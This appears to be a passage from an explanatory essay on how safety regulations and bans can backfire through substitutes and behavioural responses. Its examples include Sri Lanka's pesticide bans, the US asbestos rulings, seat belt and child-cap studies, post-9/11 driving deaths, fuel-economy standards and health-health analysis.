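The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on persistent pollutants, ended the use of DDT in farming but let countries keep spraying it against disease. This removes most of the harm from DDT, since farms had used far more of it than malaria programmes, and keeps the harm from losing DDT close to zero.

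Bisphenol A (BPA), an ingredient of hard plastics and till receipts, can imitate the hormone oestrogen. As regulators and shoppers turned against it, manufacturers sold "BPA-free" goods that often contained bisphenol S or bisphenol F, which have nearly the same structure. Johanna Rochester and Ashley Bolden reviewed 32 studies of the two in 2015. On average, bisphenol F was about as potent an oestrogen as BPA, and bisphenol S about a third as potent, though results varied widely. Chemists call this kind of replacement a *regrettable substitution*. If a replacement is as harmful as the original and takes over all of its use, the net gain is zero. But hormonal activity in a laboratory doesn't necessarily mean illness in people, so it remains uncertain whether these replacements are as harmful as BPA.

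### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

Both of the substitution effects that seemed likely from Sri Lanka's pesticide bans proved small. In 1995 the country had one of the highest suicide rates in the world, about 47 per 100,000 people, and swallowing pesticide was the most common method. Many people took whatever was in the house during a brief crisis, so their survival depended heavily on which product the family had bought. The government banned the most toxic pesticides in stages, completing a ban on the classes the World Health Organization rated most hazardous in 1995 and adding endosulfan in 1998.

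One fear was that people would kill themselves by another method. The other was that insects would destroy crops, leaving farmers poorer and food scarcer.

By 2005 the suicide rate had halved. David Gunnell and colleagues counted 19,769 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years. They found that unemployment, alcohol, divorce and the civil war did not explain the timing of the fall. Hospital records suggest that a change in pesticides did. Darren Roberts and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2003 that admissions for pesticide poisoning rose by more than half during the 1990s, while the proportion of patients who died fell. People were still poisoning themselves, but with products they were more likely to survive if treated. Better hospital care may also have contributed.

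A second round of bans, between 2008 and 2011, covered the weedkiller paraquat and two insecticides. Duleeka Knipe and colleagues compared suicide rates before and after the last of these bans took effect.

| Suicides per 100,000 people | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| By pesticide | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| By all other methods | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| Total | 18.3 | 14.3 |

Even if everyone behind the rise in other methods would otherwise have taken pesticide, that rise offset only 0.3 of the 4.3 deaths avoided, or about 7 percent. Knipe, Gunnell and Michael Eddleston later estimated that the bans had saved 93,000 lives over twenty years, at a direct cost to the government of less than $50 per life. That estimate depends on how long the suicide rate would have stayed near its 1995 peak without the bans.

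Gamini Manuweera and colleagues compared harvests before and after the bans of the 1990s, and with harvests in neighbouring countries, and found no drop in yields that they could attribute to the bans. Farmers had other insecticides that controlled the same pests and were less lethal when swallowed. In the formula, s was close to 1, but R was much smaller than B and L was close to zero.

After the 1995 ban, many farmers switched to endosulfan, which causes prolonged seizures. Roberts and colleagues found that deaths from endosulfan rose from 1 in 1994 to 50 in 1998. The government then banned endosulfan, and within three years deaths from it had fallen to 3.

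Sri Lanka's 2021 ban, which critics of pesticide bans sometimes cite, was a different policy from the earlier bans, which removed a few products that had adequate replacements and left fertiliser alone. In spring 2021 the government stopped imports of all synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, intending to make the whole country's farming organic at once. Farmers had nowhere near enough organic fertiliser to replace the synthetic kind. The government reversed the policy in November, but the main rice harvest that followed was still more than a third smaller than the year before.

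### The asbestos ban in court

American judges have disagreed about how much an agency must know about replacements before it bans something. The leading case is *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

In 1989 EPA used the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) to ban almost every product containing asbestos, in three stages ending in 1996–97. It expected the ban to cost $450 million to $800 million and prevent 202 deaths by 2000, or 148 if it discounted future lives as it did future costs. The agency declined to count the harm from replacements, even though some were known carcinogens. It argued that asbestos was a serious and well-understood danger, and that regulators shouldn't wait to measure the risk of every alternative.

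The court accepted that replacements might well be safer than asbestos but called this an educated guess. It wrote that "a death is a death", whether asbestos or a toxic substitute causes it.

Brakes accounted for more than two-thirds of the lives EPA expected to save. New cars already came with asbestos-free brakes designed for them. Older cars had brakes designed around asbestos, and an engineering study commissioned by EPA did not establish whether replacement linings would be as safe. EPA estimated that banning asbestos brakes would save about 102 discounted lives over thirteen years, or roughly eight a year. About 44,600 people died on American roads in 1990. If weaker brakes had raised that number by one death in 5,700, the extra deaths would have cancelled the benefit.

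That break-even point makes the court's worry reasonable. But crash statistics could not detect a change that small, so neither EPA nor the manufacturers could have proved their case by counting deaths.

The court's treatment of water pipes is less convincing. EPA expected a ban on asbestos-cement pipe to save about three lives in thirteen years. The most likely replacement was PVC, a plastic made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. The court pointed out that PVC plants might cause as many as twenty deaths a year. But that figure covered the whole PVC industry, most of which would exist with or without the ban. Only the risk from the extra PVC needed to replace asbestos pipe belongs in R. The court was more convincing when it cited EPA's admission that making the two kinds of pipe might carry similar cancer risks for an individual. If so, the ban on pipes would have achieved little,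 at a cost of $43 million to $76 million per life saved.

The Fifth Circuit also found problems with the rule that didn't involve replacements. TSCA then required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" adequate restriction, but EPA had compared a total ban only with no further action under the Act. It had not calculated how many lives stricter workplace controls would save. The court held that comparing the ban with no further action inflated its benefits. It also objected that EPA had counted lives saved only up to 2000, then used uncounted lives saved after that to justify very high costs. The court sent the rule back to EPA. After a clarification that November, it left in force only the ban on products that nobody was making or importing when EPA issued the rule in July 1989.

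### Did the court ask for too much?

EPA had spent ten years on the rule and compiled a record of 45,000 pages. Many of its officials, along with environmental groups and members of Congress, concluded that if that record could not justify banning asbestos, no record could justify banning any substance. EPA did not reissue the rule, and for the next quarter century it did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same section of the Act.

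In *Unreasonable Risk* (2023), the law professor Rachel Rothschild disputes that explanation. She uses documents from EPA's archives to argue that the agency could have justified the ban on costs and benefits with information it already had. In her account, EPA lost because it refused to quantify many of the benefits and because it was caught up in a dispute with the White House budget office over which agency should regulate asbestos.

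The court required less of EPA on replacements than critics often suggest. The judges said explicitly that EPA did not have to seek out and test every substitute. It had to compare risks only when someone presented credible evidence that a likely substitute was dangerous. Rascoff and Revesz record that several bills in Congress in the 1990s would similarly have required agencies to describe "substitution risks" when information about them was available or someone had supplied it.

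Even this limited duty gives manufacturers an advantage, because raising a credible doubt is much easier than resolving one. A company whose product faces a ban has a strong incentive to commission studies of its rivals' products. Wiener lists asbestos brakes among his examples of lost protection, but he does not vouch for every example and thinks some claims of this kind are exaggerated. A regulator could answer such a claim without a full study by making a pessimistic estimate of the replacement's risk. If the ban still has a net benefit under that estimate, the agency has enough evidence to act. EPA's own figures suggest that the ban on asbestos pipe would not have passed this test.

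### Restricting the replacement as well

Sixteen years before the asbestos ruling, another federal court took a different view of risky substitutes. In 1974 EPA suspended most uses of aldrin and dieldrin, two related insecticides that farmers used mainly against soil pests in maize. Dieldrin caused tumours in mice, and surveys had found traces of it in almost every American tested. The manufacturer, Shell, and its allies objected that farmers would switch to other pesticides with risks of their own. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (1975), the appeals court in Washington upheld the suspension and refused to treat a risky substitute as a reason to keep aldrin and dieldrin in use.

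Differences between the two statutes explain part of the contrast. Pesticide law required the manufacturer to show that its product was safe, whereas TSCA required EPA to justify a ban. A suspension was also an interim measure, in force while the agency held fuller hearings.

A practical argument also supports the earlier ruling. If a dangerous substitute could block a ban, two dangerous products could both stay on the market indefinitely, each because users might switch to the other. A regulator with power over both can avoid this by restricting both. EPA did so in this case at the end of 1975, when it suspended most uses of heptachlor and chlordane, close chemical relatives that maize farmers also used against soil pests. Sri Lanka did the same with endosulfan. The European Union went further in December 2024, when it banned BPA in food packaging together with other bisphenols that it classes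 as hazardous, to keep manufacturers from switching between them.

The regulator can lower R, so it is no longer a fixed property of the replacement. In the PVC case, EPA's own studies suggested that strict controls might cut the plants' death toll from twenty a year to one.

But restricting the replacement takes time. Sri Lanka needed three years to ban endosulfan, and people died from it in the meantime. The strategy also works only if rules can remove the danger. EPA told the Fifth Circuit that the vehicle safety agency, NHTSA, would soon regulate asbestos-free brakes. The judges answered that a standard would not help if nobody could make a safe lining for an old brake. And a regulator who bans one replacement after another may eventually leave users with nothing that works, and then L becomes the term to worry about.

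### The asbestos rule since 2016

Congress rewrote TSCA in 2016 and removed the "least burdensome" requirement. EPA must now ignore costs when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. If the chemical does, EPA must restrict it enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable. The agency must still consider costs when it chooses among restrictions. Before banning a chemical, it must also consider, "to the extent practicable", whether feasible alternatives that benefit health or the environment will be available.

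EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) applied the new test to chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American industry still used. By then, asbestos brakes made up only about 0.002 percent of the replacement market, and alternatives cost about $5 more per brake. This suggests that the technical obstacle to replacing asbestos in brakes in 1991 was temporary, though it can't show how an immediate ban would have affected drivers of older cars.

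The main remaining use of asbestos was in eight chemical plants, which made chlorine in cells divided by asbestos diaphragms. The alternatives contain more PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, some of them known to be harmful. But they also last several times longer than asbestos diaphragms, so EPA said it could not tell whether total exposure to PFAS would go up or down. It judged that the benefit of removing a known carcinogen outweighed that uncertainty. Unlike in 1989, the agency addressed the substitute's risk openly, but it still relied on judgement instead of an estimate.

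Lost protection was a more immediate concern. The eight plants had about a third of the country's capacity to make chlorine, which waterworks use to kill microbes. EPA had proposed a two-year deadline, and companies warned that it could interrupt the supply. The final rule gives most plants five years. A company converting several plants to the more complex membrane technology can take eight years for the second and twelve for the third. Meanwhile, the rule requires controls on workers' exposure. The longer schedule leaves some workers exposed for more years to keep the supply of disinfectant steadier.

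EPA estimated that the ban's measurable reduction in cancer was worth just $3,000 to $6,000 a year, partly because only about 160 people worked with or near the diaphragms. It also expected the newer technology to use less electricity, which could reduce air pollution by an amount worth millions of dollars a year. This ancillary benefit may be hundreds of times larger than the measured reduction in the target risk, although EPA did not base its decision on it. The quantified costs range from a small saving to more than $43 million a year, depending on the discount rate and the price of caustic soda, the plants' other main product.

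EPA considered reopening the rule in 2025 but dropped the idea that July. Industry groups argued in court that the ban went too far, while a trade union and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* because none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them or their members. The rule is the first asbestos ban under TSCA to survive an appeal, according to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman 2026).

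The court did not decide whether EPA had considered the replacements adequately, so the ruling offers other bans little protection. Two months earlier, a different panel of the same court had struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. That rule had prohibited 40 of the chemical's 53 uses, according to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). The asbestos ban remains in force, and the last diaphragm must be out of use by May 2036.

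## Safety rules that change how people and firms behave

A ban sends a product's users looking for a substitute, while a safety rule usually leaves the product on sale but can still change how people use it. Drivers may go faster in cars that protect them better, and parents may leave a medicine bottle within a toddler's reach because it has a safety cap. Such responses can cancel some or all of the safety gain, and sometimes leave people in more danger than before.

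Behavioral responses to safety rules take three forms. In *risk compensation*, people who have better protection choose to take more risk, as when a driver who knows that the seat belt works drives faster to get home sooner. In *lulling*, people overestimate how much danger a device removes and drop a precaution they still need. In *switching*, people leave the regulated activity for a more dangerous one, as when a family drives instead of flying to avoid long airport queues.

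Analysts measure a behavioural response by the share of the safety gain it offsets. If a device would save 100 lives with behaviour unchanged, but people then drive less carefully and 30 more die as a result, the offset is 30 percent. An offset above 100 percent means the rule causes more deaths than it prevents.

### What it would take to cancel a seat belt

In a hypothetical country where nobody wears a seat belt, 35,000 people a year die inside cars, and 5,000 pedestrians and cyclists are killed by them. Laboratory evidence suggests that belts prevent 40 to 50 percent of deaths among front-seat occupants in crashes. If belts prevented 45 percent of all deaths inside cars, and everyone wore one and drove as before, total deaths would fall from 40,000 to 24,250.

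Crashes would have to become 65 percent more common to bring total deaths back to 40,000. Deaths outside cars would then rise from 5,000 to about 8,250. Seat belts don't directly affect pedestrians, so researchers look at deaths outside cars for signs that drivers have become more careless.

### Peltzman and the car safety rules of the 1960s

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, an energy-absorbing steering column, a stronger windscreen, dual brakes and a padded instrument panel, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would be 20 percent higher without these devices.

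In 1975 Sam Peltzman tested that claim as he had tested the drug amendments, by comparing actual deaths with a projection from the years before the rules. The total seemed to be no different. The rules seemed to have saved some people inside cars, but more pedestrians had died and there were more non-fatal crashes. Peltzman concluded that these harms offset the benefit almost completely.

A full offset is easier to believe for these rules than for universal belt use, because a 20 percent rise in fatal crashes would have been enough to cancel the gain. The result is fragile for the same reason, since a projection can easily be wrong by 20 percent. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed the time-series equations and found them too unstable to support predictions. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, disputed the idea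 that drivers have a "demand for risk" and objected that Peltzman's totals mixed regulated cars with vehicles the rules didn't cover, such as motorcycles, which were becoming more popular.

A more direct test is to compare cars that had the devices with cars that didn't. *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981) did this using records of 236,000 vehicles from 1975 to 1978, adjusting for each vehicle's type and age. It estimated that the standards prevented about 37,000 deaths. The regulated cars were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, while Peltzman's theory predicts that they would be in more.

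Economists who reanalyzed the national totals disagreed about the size of the offset. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some, but it was much smaller than the engineering gains. *Buckle up or slow down* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found a substantial offset, but the estimate was imprecise and depended partly on the mathematical form of the equation.

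Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) faulted earlier studies for relying on aggregate data and studied individual drivers in Washington State instead. They found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. Injuries are a different measure from deaths, and NHTSA uses data on fatal crashes to estimate how many lives airbags save.

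Peltzman has since called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" that he would ask an undergraduate to redo. He has never advised anyone against wearing a seat belt, but in Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he still holds that people respond to protection and says the remaining debate is about how much they do.

### What seat belt laws did

American states began requiring people to wear seat belts in different years, starting in December 1984. This gave researchers a much better experiment than a single national change would have. In their 2003 paper *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav used these differences in timing to correct an error in earlier work.

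Some earlier studies found that more people died where more people wore seat belts, and took this as evidence of risk compensation. But people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so danger could be causing belt use. Cohen and Einav therefore looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws caused. Legislatures don't pass these laws in response to short-term hazards such as icy roads, so these changes are less likely to reflect local danger.

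The apparent harm to people outside cars then disappeared. Belt use clearly reduced deaths among occupants and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among other people. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising national belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the government's estimate of 5,536.

That gap more likely exists because cautious people, who were already less likely to crash, obey a new law first. The pedestrian data don't support reading it as an offset of 46 to 73 percent. The test can miss some riskier driving, though, since a belted driver who speeds on an empty road endangers nobody outside the car. That harm would appear only as a smaller benefit to occupants.

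*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced occupant deaths by 5 to 9 percent. Most of the paper's models showed no rise in deaths outside cars, but when states were weighted by population, three of four models showed a rise in states that had strengthened an existing law. The evidence therefore suggests that the offset for belts is close to zero, though it doesn't rule out a small one.

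### Safety caps and the lulling effect

In 1972 the FDA required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other medicines. Kip Viscusi compared poisonings before and after in a 1984 study and found no significant effect on the trend in aspirin poisonings. Poisonings of children under five by other painkillers, which did not yet need the caps, rose from 1.1 per 1,000 children in 1971 to 1.5 in 1980.

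Rising sales explained about half of that increase. Viscusi attributed the other 47 percent, or roughly 3,500 poisonings a year, to parents who had become less careful. Some left the caps off because they were hard to open. Others trusted the caps too much and left medicines within reach, including bottles without safety caps, since people tend to store all their medicines the same way. On these figures the offset is more than 100 percent, because the caps did not reduce aspirin poisonings and increased poisonings by other drugs.

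Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous* repeats Viscusi's conclusion but reports the 3,500 poisonings as deaths. That can't be right, because the CDC, the American public health agency, counted 58 deaths among children under five from aspirin and its substitutes in 1970, before the rule, and 18 in 1978.

A fall in deaths alone doesn't refute Viscusi, because aspirin poisonings might have fallen without caps. *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, from the US consumer safety regulator CPSC, adjusted for how much medicine people took and for the general decline in accidental child deaths. It estimated that caps on aspirin and prescription medicines had saved about 700 children since the early 1970s. CDC's figures also cast doubt on a general decline in parents' caution, because emergency visits for swallowing products that didn't need safety caps rose only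 from 3.2 to 3.3 per 1,000 young children.

The two sides also counted different outcomes. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a recent review, describes a safety cap as a way to delay a child, not a complete barrier. A child who needs several minutes to open a bottle may still be counted as a poisoning case, but has less time to swallow a fatal dose. The review credits caps with large reductions in deaths, but notes that more than half of child poisonings still involve packaging that meets the standard.

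Rascoff and Revesz question whether lulling is as common as the theory suggests. A safety cap could just as easily remind parents that medicines are dangerous and make them more careful. Lulling also does harm only if people underestimate the remaining danger by more than they underestimated the original one. Other research on risk finds that people often exaggerate small dangers.

Risk compensation can benefit the person who takes the extra risk. Suppose a driver wears a seat belt and speeds up from 60 to 65 mph. If nobody else is at risk, the driver has traded some safety for time and presumably prefers the result, but a count of deaths records only the lost safety. A parent lulled into carelessness by a safety measure, by contrast, gets nothing worth having in return for the extra danger.

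### From aircraft to cars after September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 made many Americans afraid to fly, and some drove instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months of 1996–2000. He found 353 extra deaths, more than the 266 people who died on the four hijacked aircraft (Science News, *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*). In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he showed that traffic on interstate highways stayed higher for a year, and he estimated about 1,500 extra road deaths in that year.

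In *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon controlled for weather, road conditions and the long-term trend, and estimated 344 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001 and about 2,170 in all. Another version of their abstract gives 327 a month and as many as 2,300 in all. To check that bad roads weren't responsible, they compared private drivers with commercial drivers, who face the same conditions. Blalock told The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that only private driving deaths had risen.

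Their estimate for the final months of 2001 is about three times Gigerenzer's, and a rough calculation suggests it is too high to be explained only by people driving instead of flying. American airlines had been carrying passengers about 40 billion domestic miles a month, and lost perhaps a fifth of that. If every lost mile had been driven by someone alone in a car, at the average rate of 1.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, about 120 more people would have died each month, or 360 over three months, which is close to Gigerenzer's figure. Many travellers stayed at home, so even 360 is an overestimate. Either something else was making private driving more dangerous, or the model attributed some unrelated deaths to the attacks.

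People elsewhere reacted differently. After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, Spaniards took fewer trains, but car travel did not increase. After the 2005 bombings in London, some people switched from the Underground to bicycles. In *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, Ayton, Murray and Hampton counted 214 extra cyclist casualties over six months, a rise of 15.4 percent, and found no detectable rise in car accidents. Whether people switch to another form of transport seems to depend on their opportunity to do so as well as on fear. Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer reached a similar conclusion within the United States, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Fear and Driving Opportunity Motivated Changes in Driving Behavior After 9/11*.

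Airport security remains in place after fear of terrorism fades. *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an estimate that the delays and added costs at airports lead enough short-haul passengers to drive instead of fly to cause 500 or more road deaths a year.

### Child seats on aircraft

In the United States, a child under two can fly free on a parent's lap. Around 2000, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) planned to require a child seat instead. Parents would have had to buy another ticket, raising the total fare for a couple with a baby by half.

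Paediatric researchers Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman (2003) calculated how many families would have to switch to driving before a rule requiring child safety seats on planes caused more deaths than it prevented. Air crashes that a small child could survive only with a seat are extremely rare, and the researchers estimated that the rule would prevent about 0.4 air-crash deaths a year. Extra road deaths would cancel out that benefit if 5 to 10 percent of families drove instead. The threshold depended on the length of the trip, the kind of driver and how well the seats worked, but was unlikely to exceed 15 percent.

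These figures imply that if every affected family drove, there would be 4 to 8 extra road deaths a year (0.4 divided by 0.10 or by 0.05). That is small by the standards of road safety, but ten to twenty times the benefit.

A break-even point doesn't show that families would switch to driving. Some would pay for the ticket, and others would stay home, which adds no danger. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, kept recommending child seats and doubted that so many families would drive instead. The FAA dropped its plan in 2005, citing the danger of driving. If airlines gave babies a free or very cheap seat, few families would have a reason to switch, and the rule could save lives, though not many.

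Even with no switching, each dollar the rule added to a family's round trip raised the cost of preventing one death by $6.4 million. At $200 a trip, that comes to about $1.3 billion per death prevented.

### Fuel economy and the weight of cars

Congress created fuel-economy standards in 1975 to save oil. The law required each manufacturer's new cars to average 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, although the regulator, NHTSA, could change that figure. Manufacturers could comply by improving engines, making cars lighter, or selling more small ones.

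In a head-on collision, a light car undergoes a larger change of speed than a heavy one, and this largely determines who dies. For a car of mass m₁ hitting a car of mass m₂ at closing speed v, the change is

v × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

When two 4,000-pound cars collide at a closing speed of 60 mph, each changes speed by 30 mph. If one of them weighs 3,000 pounds instead, its speed changes by 34 mph and the heavier car's by 26. A common rule of thumb is that the risk of death rises with the fourth power of this change. By that rule, total deaths are about 12 percent higher in the unequal collision than in the equal one. If both cars weigh 3,000 pounds, each changes speed by 30 mph and the extra deaths disappear. In this calculation, the extra deaths come from the difference in weight between the cars, which a standard can widen or narrow.

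In the most influential early estimate, published in 1989, Robert Crandall and John Graham calculated that fuel economy standards had made that year's cars about 500 pounds lighter than they would otherwise have been. They used the statistical relationship between weight and deaths to estimate that this raised occupants' risk of death by 14 to 27 percent, causing 2,200 to 3,900 extra deaths over the 1989 cars' ten years on the road. Rascoff and Revesz describe the finding as thousands of deaths a year, which is also correct once ten such model years are on the road together.

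In 2002 a National Academies committee studied the weight that American cars lost in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The majority concluded that the shift to lighter, smaller vehicles had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths in 1993. Fuel economy standards were responsible for only part of that shift, because high petrol prices had also raised demand for small cars. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, dissented. They argued that deaths might not rise at all if all vehicles became proportionally lighter, and that the data could not separate the effect of weight from the effects of size and of who was driving.

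In 2013, the economist Mark Jacobsen estimated the danger of each type of vehicle separately from the habits of its drivers. Minivans, for example, have low death rates partly because cautious parents drive them, so a reckless driver who switches to a minivan won't become equally safe. Jacobsen then modelled how a stricter fuel-economy standard would change what people bought. In his model, with separate standards for cars and light trucks, as American law then had, each extra mile per gallon led to about 150 more deaths a year. With a single standard for both, or with targets that varied with a vehicle's size, the number of deaths barely changed. A single standard moves some people out of heavy trucks and into cars, which makes them less dangerous to everyone else.

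In 2017, Antonio Bento, Kevin Gillingham and Kevin Roth reached the opposite conclusion, that the original fuel economy standards had saved lives on balance. They estimated how the standards had changed the whole distribution of vehicle weights, not only the average. The gap between heavy and light vehicles had widened, which increases deaths, but the average weight had fallen, so people were less likely to be hit by a very heavy vehicle. They estimated that the lower average prevented more deaths than the wider gap caused.

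Crandall and Graham focused on the occupants of the lighter car, while Bento and his colleagues fully counted the people it might hit. This choice, more than any new fact about crashes, explains why they disagree about whether fuel economy standards increase or reduce deaths.

### The fuel-economy case in court

Judges faced the question long before economists had answered it. NHTSA had lowered the standard for several years in the late 1980s but declined to lower it for 1990. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, sued, arguing that the standard would raise the price of large, safe cars, so people would buy smaller ones or keep their old ones.

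In *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. NHTSA* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the agency had avoided the safety issue. Judge Stephen Williams pointed out that NHTSA itself accepted that small cars were less safe. If so, a rule that made large cars harder to buy would lead to more deaths, and the agency owed the public "reasonable candor" about that. He cited Crandall and Graham's study.

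Judge Abner Mikva dissented because he thought NHTSA had already considered these predictions and reasonably rejected them. He did not deny that the agency had to consider the tradeoff. The court sent the decision back without ordering a lower standard. NHTSA kept the 27.5 figure and explained it more fully, and the same court accepted the decision in 1995.

The ruling made the agency address an effect it had preferred not to discuss. It did not settle the size of the effect, and if Bento and his colleagues are right, the court was wrong about its direction. Williams's argument about buyers was sound, but it did not consider the people in the other vehicle in a collision.

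### Weaker standards as a safety measure

By 2018 NHTSA was setting a separate fuel-economy target for each size of vehicle, so manufacturers gained little by making cars smaller. The argument that strict standards cause deaths now depended mainly on prices and driving habits. Strict standards make new cars more expensive, so people keep older cars that protect them less. The standards also make each mile cheaper to drive, so people drive more (the *rebound effect*) and crash more.

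In August 2018 NHTSA and EPA proposed to freeze fuel economy standards at their 2020 level and predicted that this would prevent about 12,700 deaths. They attributed only a small fraction of those deaths to lighter cars.

That December, eleven economists and engineers, including Bento and Jacobsen, criticised the analysis in *Science*. The agencies predicted that the freeze would make new cars cheaper, which should leave the fleet the same size or larger, yet their model showed six million fewer vehicles on the road in 2029. They had modelled new-car sales and the scrapping of old cars separately, without keeping the two consistent. In the model, fewer vehicles meant fewer miles driven and fewer deaths, so the freeze appeared to save lives.

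EPA's own staff had already reported in a June 2018 memo that, once they corrected the errors, the freeze would cause an average of 17 more deaths a year between 2036 and 2045, whereas the original model had shown fewer deaths. This is a small increase for a country where tens of thousands of people die on the roads each year, but the agencies had presented safety as a leading reason for the freeze.

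The final rule, issued in spring 2020, let the standards rise by 1.5 percent a year instead of about 5 percent. The agencies revised their models and now expected the rule to prevent 3,300 road deaths. Critics replied that much of the remaining benefit came from people driving less because fuel cost more. As with the belted driver who speeds up, a count of deaths includes the danger avoided by skipping those trips but omits the trips' value. The agencies' own analysis also projected several hundred extra early deaths from air pollution.

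NHTSA raised the 2020 standards in 2022 and again in 2024, to about 50 miles per gallon by 2031. In July 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing the fuel-economy standards to zero, and in December 2025 NHTSA proposed lowering the 2031 target to about 34.5, again arguing that cheaper new cars would save lives. A manufacturer that pays no fine has little reason to build lighter or more expensive cars to comply, so in 2026 the standard matters less for safety than either side estimated.

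### When one more response changes the sign

A hypothetical fuel-economy standard shows why the estimates kept reversing. The analyst adds one behavioral response at a time and keeps a running total of the change in road deaths per year.

| Response added to the model | Change in deaths | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter cars protect their own occupants less | +300 | +300 |
| Lighter cars do less harm to the people they hit | −340 | −40 |
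| Higher prices keep old cars in use | +90 | +50 |
| Higher prices mean fewer cars and fewer miles | −80 | −30 |
| Cheaper miles lead people to drive more | +110 | +80 |

The net effect changes sign with each new row. An analyst who stopped after the second or fourth row would report that the standard saves lives, while one who stopped after any other row would report that it causes more deaths than it prevents. Each could be right about every row they included.

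More data on the same rows may also fail to show whether the net effect is positive or negative. If each figure is uncertain by 20 percent and the errors are independent, the final total is 80 plus or minus about 96. The net effect is small because large effects nearly cancel, so modest errors in them can reverse it.

Even without a rule for where to stop tracing effects, an analyst can at any stage estimate the largest plausible response that the model leaves out and compare it with the running total. For seat belts, the omitted response is very unlikely to cancel the gain, since crashes would have to become about 65 percent more common, and no study of belt laws has found an increase close to that. For the rule on child seats in aircraft, it plausibly could, because the benefit of 0.4 lives a year would disappear if one family in ten or twenty chose to drive instead.

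## Deaths attributed to the cost of regulation

The proposed rule on child seats in aircraft could have cost more than $1 billion for each death it prevented. A cost-benefit analyst would say that the money could do more good elsewhere. A health-health analyst would go further and say that spending on this scale kills people, perhaps a dozen for each life the rule saves.

Around 1980, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky popularised the argument, under the slogan "richer is safer", that a costly enough rule will cause more deaths than it prevents, even if it works as intended and has no side effects. According to this argument, firms pass on the cost of complying through higher prices, lower wages or lower profits, which leaves people with less to spend. People with less money die younger because they buy less medical care, older cars and worse food.

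To tell whether a rule saves lives on net, an analyst needs to know how much lost income causes one death. This amount is the *cost-per-life-saved cutoff*, because a rule that spends more than this per life saved causes more deaths than it prevents. If the cutoff is $50 million, a rule that costs $500 million causes ten deaths and must save more than ten people to reduce total deaths.

### Two ways to estimate the cutoff

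The direct method compares death rates at different incomes. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, published the first such estimate in 1990, using American data from 1960. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, illustrates the relationship in *Risk-Risk Analysis* (1992). As a man's family income rises from $15,000 to $20,000, his annual risk of death falls from 9 in 1,000 to about 8 in 1,000. A thousand such men would therefore need a combined $5 million more a year to avoid one death a year. By the same relationship, taking $5 million a year from them would cause one. Keeney's estimates of the loss that causes one death ranged from $3.14 million to $7.25 million in 1980 dollars.

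Above $20,000 the curve is nearly flat, so the same loss does much less harm to richer people, and the cutoff depends on who pays. Keeney (1997), in *Estimating Fatalities Induced by the Economic Costs of Regulations*, estimated the cutoff at $5 million if everyone pays the same amount and about $11.5 million if people pay in proportion to their income.

The economist Kip Viscusi proposed an indirect method that doesn't compare rich people with poor people. It starts from the *value of a statistical life* (VSL), the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If each of 100,000 workers would give up $94 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, the VSL is $9.4 million.

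Suppose people spend money on their health until the last dollar is just worth it to them. At that point, an extra $9.4 million of health spending, the value of a statistical life (VSL), prevents one death. People would spend more if it prevented two and less if it prevented none. So each extra dollar prevents 1/VSL deaths.

Now take a dollar of income away. People cut their health spending by only part of that dollar, a fraction that economists call the *marginal propensity to spend on health*, or m. The lost dollar causes m/VSL deaths, and the loss that causes one death is

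cutoff = VSL / m

If m is 0.1, a group that loses $94 million cuts its health spending by $9.4 million, and one more person dies. Viscusi (1994) used this formula in *Mortality Effects of Regulatory Costs and Policy Evaluation Criteria* to estimate a cutoff of $30 million to $70 million. His full model also allows for people taking less care of themselves once a regulation protects them, which is not a result of lost income.

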